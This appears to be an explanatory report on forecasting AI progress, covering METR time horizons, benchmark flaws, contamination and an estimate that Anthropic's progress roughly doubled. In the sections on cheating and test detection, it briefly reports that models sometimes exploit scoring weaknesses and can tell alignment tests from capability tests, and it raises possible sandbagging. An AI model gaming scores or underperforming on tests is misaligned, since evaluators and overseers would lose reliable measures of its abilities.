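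The organiser should publish the current record with the question, so that anyone can later score the forecasts "no change" and "the trend continues" as well. Forecasters should give full probability distributions, and the organiser should publish them all before the result is known. To learn anything about calibration, the organiser then has to repeat the question for several years and also ask questions that a single new model is unlikely to settle, such as how much electricity data centres use.

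## How well do we know what AI can do today?

The "no change" and "trend continues" baselines both start from the current record, which is an estimate. METR puts the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, according to figures METR published in January. A forecaster who treats the 12-hour estimate as exact ignores an interval equal to about 16 months of progress at that pace.

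### From test results to a time horizon

METR's January 2026 suite contains 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check whether the result is right.

To find out how long each task takes a person, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and asks them to work quickly. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody has tried a task or nobody has succeeded, a researcher estimates its length.

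An AI system attempts each task six to eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

The numbers h and β describe the system, and METR chooses the values that make its actual passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds:

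odds of success = (h / t)^β

An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. Setting the odds to 4 and solving for t gives:

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6, which gives an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. On this curve, the model has a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task and a 37% chance of completing a 30-hour one.

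Many tasks are similar, so METR sorts them into about 80 families and gives each task in a large family less weight. To calculate the interval, it repeatedly resamples the families, tasks and attempts at random and refits the curve each time. The width of the interval mostly shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite.

The hours in METR's "time horizon" are human working time, used as a measure of a task's difficulty. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The name is easy to misunderstand, and *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes METR as testing how long AI systems can handle difficult tasks autonomously. A thousand one-hour problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could share them out.

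### Too few long tasks

METR's January suite was an attempt to keep up with improving models. It has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, and the other 26 times are estimates.

Revising the task suite changed the estimated time horizons of the same models. GPT-5's rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while that of an early version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. Ajeya Cotra had used the older Opus 4.5 figure for her forecast two weeks earlier. The new estimates were within the old intervals. They were also more precise, as the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

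That precision was gone within weeks. METR can measure a model's ability precisely only if the suite includes both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence for an upper limit on its ability. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged suite nearly saturated.

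In May, METR estimated a time horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Relative to the estimate, this interval is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but its upper end is still not trustworthy. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so any estimate above that depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

The chart also omits some of the best models. METR needs at least a week or two to test a model and skips some entirely. On its page, it lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as models without a time horizon. Public models may therefore already exceed the highest point on the chart.

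METR's update of 20 November 2026 added some tasks estimated to take people much longer and some that were more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who uses the coding figure as a starting point for AI research in general will therefore start too high.

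### How much the analysis matters

Alexander Barry of METR studied how much the estimates depend on statistical choices. He began with an error that METR corrected in March 2026. METR's software had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%, so the strongest models seemed able to do longer tasks than they could. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

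A similar distortion remains in the corrected method. It picks the most probable curve, which is the one with the best logarithmic score, and that score heavily penalizes confident mistakes. AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks, where a steep curve would predict almost certain success. A flatter curve therefore scores best, even if it fits the longer tasks less well.

Barry showed the effect by altering the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% time horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

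Errors in the task lengths also affect time horizons. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably have them partly because somebody overestimated their length, which inflates the time horizons of the best models. To correct for this, he added more random error to the lengths, measured how the time horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error.

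The table shows what several of Barry's analyses imply for the same model.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's published method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | About 9 h |
| Same steepness β for all AI systems | About 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
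| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 h 20 min |

All of these figures are lower than the published one, though even the last is just inside the published interval. The version with the same steepness for all systems was the best at predicting results on task families that Barry had held back, so it deserves particular attention. The correction for task lengths is much less reliable. When he added as much error as he thinks the data already contain, the time horizon sometimes didn't change and sometimes more than doubled.

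Eight or nine hours is therefore probably a better guess at the model's ability than twelve. But if a question resolves by METR's published figure, the forecaster has to predict that figure, including any bias in the method.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than the individual time horizon estimates. The interval around each estimate shows how much the estimate might change if METR used an entirely new set of tasks. Two models that attempt the same tasks share much of that error, so METR can be fairly sure that Opus 4.6 is better than Opus 4.5 without knowing either time horizon precisely.

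### Unrealistic tasks and the 50% threshold

Some critics think the measure is flawed in ways that better statistics can't fix. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that it provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. His first objection is that the tasks are contrived, as METR largely concedes in its own paper. A program has to be able to score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended goals or value judgements. The tasks involve no cooperation or competition with others, and few require careful use of a limited resource or penalize mistakes.

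Witkin also objects that METR took its human times from a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR describes the people it hires as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It thinks its times are probably too long, because these people lack the background of someone who does the same work every day. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours.

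If all the human times were double what they should be, every time horizon would double too, but the order of the models and their rate of improvement would stay the same. Witkin's objection is more serious if the error grows with the length of the task, which is quite possible because nearly all the measured times are for shorter tasks. The objection therefore matters most for the newest models, which forecasters start from.

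METR responds to doubts about realism by limiting its claims. It found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. In other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. The November update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* fits this view, reporting that agents completed only 46% of real research tasks that take people two to four hours.

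Gary Marcus has criticised the 50% threshold. Most work requires much higher reliability, and a tool that fails half the time is of limited use to people who can't tell in advance when it will fail. A higher threshold reduces the figure for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 70 minutes.

A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of the same length, so a 50% time horizon doesn't mean the model has a 50% chance on each task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who learns which tasks the model can do, and gives it those, will see it fail much less than half the time.

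METR also publishes the 80% time horizon but is reluctant to go higher. Measuring a 99% time horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. The 80% figure is also uncertain because it depends heavily on how the curve treats failures on easy tasks. Barry found that reasonable alternatives can as much as double it for recent models.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

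A benchmark can also give the wrong starting point because models have seen its answers or because its tests are wrong. SWE-bench Verified had both problems. Before OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026, it examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which its model o3 had failed to solve reliably, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 (about 82 tasks). Some tests rejected working fixes because they required details missing from the problem report, such as a particular function name.

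OpenAI also found that leading models, including its own, could reproduce the human-written fix or specific wording from the problem report for some tasks. This suggests contamination, meaning the test material was in the training data. Contamination is hard to avoid here because the tasks come from public software projects that AI companies use for training.

Faulty tests lower the score and contamination raises it, but the two errors don't simply cancel out. If a test requires a function name that appears only in the human fix, a model that has memorised the fix can pass where a better programmer would fail. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. Once a model can solve nearly all the other tasks, further gains may reflect memory more than skill.

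METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private to reduce this risk. When Barry left out the public tasks, most models' results changed by only 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's result fell by 40%. Nearly all the difference came from a few machine-learning problems in RE-Bench, including one that Opus 4.6 solved every time and Opus 4.5 had never solved.

Contamination would produce this pattern, but Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also particularly good at this kind of optimisation problem generally. Barry thinks the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

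### Tools, budgets and cheating

Elicitation, the prompts, tools and computing budget a tester uses to get the best out of a system, is a further source of error. METR had a chance to measure its effect when it replaced the software that runs its tests. METR ran five models on the same tasks in both set-ups:

| Model | Old set-up | New set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min |
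| o3 | 94 min | 78 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min |

Some of these differences are luck, since a model doesn't get the same result every time. But GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher scores in the old set-up, and METR concluded that these two models were somewhat sensitive to changes in set-up. On the larger January suite, the two set-ups gave nearly the same time horizons for the three models METR tested in both.

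The effect is small compared with METR's intervals, but both set-ups came from testers who work hard to get good results. METR first tries each model on separate tasks, chooses the tools that suit it and fixes avoidable failures. It also checks whether the model had a large enough budget. A tester who skips these steps can easily underestimate a model, and a forecaster who relies on the result may later mistake better testing for progress.

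Scores can also be too high, because a model sometimes cheats by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR searches for such cases with software and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before deciding whether to change the score. The published time horizon therefore depends partly on the reviewers' judgement.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. METR's *Notas de investigación*, a list of its research notes, describes a study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake. A model that held back on capability tests would appear weaker than it is, though the study doesn't show that models do this.

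### Models the public has not seen

Everything so far concerns systems that outsiders can test. For its report on Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, METR also saw results for three internal models that were better than any the public had seen (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). Anthropic had finished training the first in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). All three were still unreleased when the report came out, so the public was at least three months behind Anthropic.

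The gap in ability between the internal and public models is harder to estimate, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, so these figures are weak evidence, but they suggest the gap is not trivial.

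For a forecast a few months ahead, the gap between companies' unreleased models and public ones can matter more than the rate of progress. The best public score would stay the same only if companies released none of the better models they already have, or if those models did no better on that particular test. Forecasting what public models will do next spring therefore depends partly on predicting release dates, which company employees can do much better than outsiders.

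### When forecasters start from the wrong figure

Forecasts can also be wrong because forecasters start from outdated figures. The AI Digest survey for 2025 gave respondents an outdated figure for AI companies' combined revenue, about a quarter too low. Their median forecast was $16 billion a year, which implied 3.4-fold growth. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $21.8 billion. Actual revenue was $30.4 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for about 40% of the error.

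The starting score for Cybench, the benchmark of security competitions, was ten points too low. If respondents had expected the same gain in log-odds from the correct score of 45%, their median forecast would have been 71% instead of 62%, and the error would have been 11 points instead of 20.

In these two cases, the forecasters judged the pace better than their results suggest. The opposite can also happen, because a starting figure that is too low can offset, and so hide, an overestimate of growth.

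The most striking case comes from a 2025 study of biological risks by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of solving practical laboratory problems until after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 already matched such teams when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, compared them in 2025.

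The mistake also affected the experts' estimates of danger. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached this level. They meant the higher figure to apply in a future decade, but AI had already reached this level. Success on a written test doesn't show that a model can guide a novice through laboratory work, so some experts might have revised the 1.5% instead of accepting it as their estimate for the present. Organisers can catch such mistakes by asking respondents what the best system can do now and checking the answers before asking about the future.

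## How far ahead can a measured trend be extended?

A trend forecast needs a starting value and a rate of growth. If the starting value is 20% too low, the forecast will be 20% too low at every date, but an error in the growth rate compounds. How far ahead a trend remains useful therefore depends mostly on how well the forecaster knows the growth rate and whether that rate stays the same.

### Measures without a ceiling

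A time horizon has no upper limit, so forecasters usually assume exponential growth. If it doubles every d months, then after t months:

time horizon = starting value × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025 the record 50% time horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Suppose a forecaster rounds this to five hours and extends the trend thirteen months, to the end of 2026. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it will double 13/7 = 1.86 times, growing by a factor of 3.6 to about 18 hours. If it doubles every four months, it will double 3.25 times and reach about 48 hours.

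The ratio between these two forecasts doubles every 9.3 months. They differ by a factor of only 1.25 after three months, 2.6 after thirteen months and more than 14 after three years. A forecaster who can't decide between the two rates can still make a useful forecast for next quarter.

Both rates are close to published ones, and they differ because of the fitting window, the period from which the forecaster includes models. In METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date. The table starts from a time horizon of five hours and extends several such trends to the end of 2026. The rate since 2023 comes from METR's January 2026 figures.

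| Data behind the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, models from 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 19 hours |
| METR's tasks, models from 2024 | 143 days | 34 hours |
| METR's tasks, models since 2023 | 131 days | 41 hours |
| SWE-bench Verified, late 2023 to 2024 | About 70 days | 250 hours |

The 95% interval for the 207-day estimate runs from 166 to 240 days, which gives forecasts from 16 to 26 hours. Every other forecast in the table lies outside that range. The interval accounts for chance variation in which tasks and attempts METR used, but it depends on the assumption that one rate has held since 2019. Kwa and colleagues also tried other ways of weighting the tasks and fitting the line, which hardly changed the result.

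A long window averages out the quirks of individual models, but it may include years when companies built models differently. A short window picks up a change sooner, but a few unusual models can determine the slope. The 70-day figure also depends on estimates of how long the SWE-bench tasks would take programmers who already knew the code. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these estimates understate the time for easier tasks most, which would make early models look weaker than they were and the trend look too steep.

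Later results did not settle which window was best. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025. Extending the trends from there to November, when Claude Opus 4.5 came out, gave 3 hours 50 minutes for the 207-day trend and 5 hours 20 minutes for the 143-day trend. The actual result lay between them. For February 2026, the two trends gave about 5 and 8 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, well above both, but its interval was wide enough to include the faster trend. Understanding AI concluded at the time that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

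Forecasts of dates vary just as much. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the time horizon would pass one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If it doubled every four months from five hours in November 2025, it would reach 167 hours in the summer of 2027, a year before that range begins.

### Scores with a ceiling

A benchmark score cannot grow exponentially for long, so forecasters usually fit a logistic curve. This curve assumes that the score rises at a rate proportional to the share of tasks solved multiplied by the share still unsolved.

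dp/dt = k × p × (1 − p)

If a benchmark score p follows a logistic curve, it rises slowly at first because models can do little, fastest at 50%, and slowly again when few tasks remain. The odds p/(1 − p) then grow exponentially, so the forecaster can extend the trend in the odds and convert the result back to a score.

If a score rises from 40% to 60% in six months, its odds rise from 40/60 = 0.67 to 60/40 = 1.5, a factor of 2.25. If the odds keep growing at that rate for another year, they reach 1.5 × 2.25² = 7.6. That corresponds to a score of 7.6/8.6, or about 88%, whereas extending the score in a straight line would give 100%.

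If 7% of the tasks are unsolvable because of faulty tests, the highest possible score is 93%, and the forecaster should calculate the odds only on the solvable tasks. Those odds rose from 40/53 = 0.75 to 60/33 = 1.82, a factor of 2.41. After another year at the same rate, they would be 1.82 × 2.41² = 10.6, so the model would solve 10.6/11.6 = 91% of the solvable tasks. The forecast score is 91% of 93%, or about 85%.

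The three-point difference matters more when forecasting dates. Without faulty tasks, the score would pass 90% about 13 months after it reached 60%. With the lower ceiling, it would take 19 months. Forecasting when a score will reach a high level therefore requires knowing how many of the benchmark's tasks are broken, which nobody may have checked if the benchmark is new.

In METR's model, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β, where h is the time horizon. If h grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals, the odds on any fixed task rise by a constant factor with each doubling, so the probability of success follows a logistic curve. With β at 0.6, as for Claude Opus 4.6, that factor is about 1.5. Scores on a benchmark with tasks of many lengths follow this curve only roughly, but a forecaster can still use the relationship to check whether her forecasts for time horizons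 and benchmark scores are consistent.

### One index from many benchmarks

A single benchmark gives a forecaster few data points before it saturates. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) pools many benchmarks to get a longer series. It gives each model one ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Models of this kind come from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who had taken different exams. Fitting the model gives the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce all the known scores. This makes it possible to compare two AI models that never took the same test, as long as other AI models' scores link their tests. Epoch AI applies the same approach to individual questions to build a separate index of mathematical ability.

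The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at exactly 130. For other record-setting models from 2024 and early 2025, it gives ranges 5 to 13 points wide. When Ajeya Cotra made her forecasts in January 2026, the top score was 154 and the index had recently been growing by 15.5 points a year. At that rate, the ranges were equivalent to about four to ten months of progress.

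To predict the score on a single benchmark, a forecaster extends the trend in the index and then reads the expected score off that benchmark's curve. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicted an ECI of 169 for the end of 2026, almost exactly one more year of the recent trend. That ECI corresponded to a score of about 85% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. She expected a score nearer 80%, because she thought progress would slow as the benchmark approached saturation.

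The record had been about 41% at the start of the year. Going from 41% to 85% over 15 points of the index multiplies the odds by about eight, so the odds double roughly every five points. By September the score was 94%, which on this curve corresponds to an ECI of about 176. Either AI in general had improved faster than 15.5 points a year, or it had improved faster in mathematics than elsewhere. A forecast based on the index cannot predict faster improvement in one field, because the index describes each model with a single number.

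The index can also give a rough forecast of time horizons. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 15.5 points a year, the horizon would double every 3.9 months, close to METR's figure of 131 days (4.3 months).

### Trend forecasts that have come due

The most detailed published test of these methods on AI agents is *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025). It compared six ways of predicting the best score on a benchmark. Two used a logistic curve to predict the score directly from the release date or the computing power used in training. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, then used it to predict the score.

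One general measure was a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The other was PC-1, a statistical summary of several benchmarks that captures the main way models' scores differ. Earlier research had found that it accounts for about 80% of the variation.

Pimpale and colleagues backtested the six methods by applying them to past data as if the later results were unknown. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table shows the typical error (the root mean square) across six benchmarks, in percentage points.

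| Intermediate step | Starting from release date | Starting from computing power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The best method missed by about eight points, even though some of the test periods lasted only two months. Forecasts based on computing power were not clearly better than those based on calendar time, which is convenient because companies seldom publish how much computing power they use.

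For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from Elo ratings, which were available for nearly all leading models. They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their own simple set-up, compared with 62.2% in the best public one. For January 2026, they predicted 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. The best scores at the end of 2025 can test only the high-elicitation forecasts, except on RE-Bench, where the only available data came from tests with little elicitation.

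| Benchmark | Trend forecast for January 2026 | AI Digest survey median | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The trend forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 16 points too low on Cybench and 0.40 too low on RE-Bench. Respondents to the AI Digest survey made almost the same errors on the first two benchmarks. Their RE-Bench forecast was far more accurate, perhaps because they allowed for how little effort testers had put into the early scores.

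Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low. They fitted the trend almost entirely to models that came before "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That may explain the misses on Cybench and RE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, they assumed a ceiling of 100%. In the worked example above, allowing for faulty tasks lowered a forecast by three points, so a lower ceiling could plausibly explain about half of the miss.

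In at least one case, their interval for a date was wide enough to include the actual date. They expected a model to reach a RE-Bench score of 1, the human experts' reference score, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A model passed that score about a year before the central date, but an interval of almost eight years is of little use for planning.

Other tests of trends have had mixed results. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by David Owen, who found that training compute predicts average performance over many tasks but not performance on individual ones. Kwa and colleagues extended the 2023 to 2025 trend on METR's longer tasks backwards and found that it agreed with the trend since 2019, although recent growth was about 20% faster. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, extending the trend did about as well as the median of all participants' forecasts.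 Trends are therefore a reasonable baseline, but their errors over one year have been large enough to change many yes-or-no answers.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Every trend forecast assumes that the rate will stay the same, but METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled suggests that it may not. The estimate compares October 2026 with March 2024 to October 2025, and it covers only well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, reached the estimate after spending eleven weeks on internal data and holding about fifteen interviews.

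The main public evidence is a version of the ECI that Anthropic calculates for its own models, including unreleased ones. This index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR describes the same change as Anthropic making as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

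The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Any index without a natural unit has this weakness. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the fit assumes, the same rise in scores represents less progress.

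METR's estimate also depends on which models are included, and it fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were counted. One explanation METR considered is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

A forecaster also needs to know whether the trend became steeper or only jumped. Suppose an index that used to rise by 15 points a year rises by 30 in one year. If that was a single jump, the forecast for next year is a rise of 15 points, but if the slope has changed, it is a rise of 30. METR thought a lasting change in slope was more likely than a jump because of results from unreleased models.

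METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, then AI adds 0.8 times the old rate and everything else adds 0.2. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI speeds it up by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. AI 2027 adopted the same factor in its November update.

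The interviews support the general idea but not the exact number. According to Brinsa, one researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and METR's team was not unanimous about the doubling.

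Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking whether the full evidence justifies moving from the public range of 1.1–2.9 to a central estimate of 2. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic did not pay METR for the work. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague review that person's work.

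Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August, it had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July.

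### Who expected less, and why

The newsletter writer Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The top of that range is METR's low case. In April, Anthropic reported that its staff felt about four times as productive with its Mythos model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that AI was as useful as every employee getting four hours of work done in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was that useful.

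He may have been right about the fourfold figure even though his forecast for overall progress now looks too low. Faster staff still have to wait for experiments and training runs, so progress speeds up by less than productivity does. The METR result mainly suggests that the gain in the rate of progress was larger than he expected.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company attributed its newest model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. Both reports can be true, because the companies use different indexes and Anthropic may rely more on AI in its research. But the difference between them makes it risky to apply Anthropic's figure to the whole industry.

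According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on staff, experiments and running its own models, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI. This matters for forecasting because an acceleration that depends on spending will end when spending growth slows, while one that comes from AI could reinforce itself.

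Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading models. A change in who leads can make the whole field appear to accelerate even if no company does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd shows this for revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Yet throughout that period, OpenAI grew 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold.

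Two companies growing at constant rates can reproduce the pattern. If one starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and the other starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their total revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. A record score can accelerate in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead. The acceleration ends once the overall rate reaches the faster company's rate.

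### Faster than exponential, or slower?

The main argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI sooner. Whether this feedback sustains itself depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. If each improvement takes twice as much research as the last but makes research only 20% faster, progress slows down. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress within twelve months, according to Zvi's excerpts from its report. But METR's view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in its conclusion.

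Another argument applies only to time horizons. If AI eventually does work of any length as reliably as people do, its time horizon will be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so at some point the doublings would have to come faster and faster. We can't infer from this when the speedup would begin.

The arguments for a slowdown concern inputs that have grown unusually fast. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, which puts growth at tenfold a year, raises the possibility that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 was an aberration. Much of the recent progress may have come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever works. Companies could increase this training quickly while it used little of their computing power, but according to the essay, that will probably not last much more than another year. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested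 instead that the main cause was letting models use more computing power for each answer, which would also imply an early return to the slower growth seen before 2024. Greenblatt has disputed this.

Money could also be a limit. The essay describes a common view that companies will eventually have to slow the growth of their computing power if general AI has not arrived. Todd points out that rising revenue pays for more computing power, so fast sales growth delays this limit. Companies could also slow down on purpose, which trend lines don't account for. Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry in September 2026 to improve its models more slowly.

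The table shows what these views imply for the next twelve months, assuming an established doubling time of four months. It also assumes that METR's speed-ups apply to time horizons too, which is reasonable if each doubling corresponds to a fixed number of index points. The last column assumes that each doubling multiplies the odds of success on a benchmark by 2^0.6, or about 1.52, and that all the tasks are solvable.

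| What happens | Growth of the time horizon in a year | A benchmark score of 60% rises to |
|---|---|---|
| Growth returns to a seven-month doubling time | 3.3 times | 75% |
| The four-month doubling time continues | 8 times | 84% |
| The first doubling takes four months and each later one 10% less time than the last | 10 times | 86% |
| Progress is 1.4 times as fast as the four-month rate | 18 times | 90% |
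| Progress is twice as fast as the four-month rate | 64 times | 95% |

Gradually shrinking doubling times make little difference to a forecast one year ahead, so someone forecasting next year's scores can largely ignore the dispute about the shape of the curve and concentrate on the current rate. Over three years, however, shrinking doubling times would multiply the time horizon by almost four million, compared with 512 with a constant doubling time of four months, and after 40 months the formula gives an infinite time horizon.

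The estimate of 1.4 for all developers is a better guide to the industry than Anthropic's 1.9, though if Anthropic sets the record, the record could rise at the company's own rate for a while. Neither figure will be easy to confirm soon. At 15.5 ECI points a year, progress 1.4 times as fast would add only about three extra points in six months, less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. A doubled rate would add about eight, which should be visible once several new models have scores.

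## Do benchmark gains show up in real work?

A forecaster who gets the growth rate right has predicted only a test result. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that even METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic rests on test scores. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published figures on how often AI agents succeed at the work their own staff give them. The success rates are much lower than benchmark results suggest, though some of the difference comes from how people count the hours.

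### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

In October 2026, OpenAI's coding agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23% in March. OpenAI reports a rise from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

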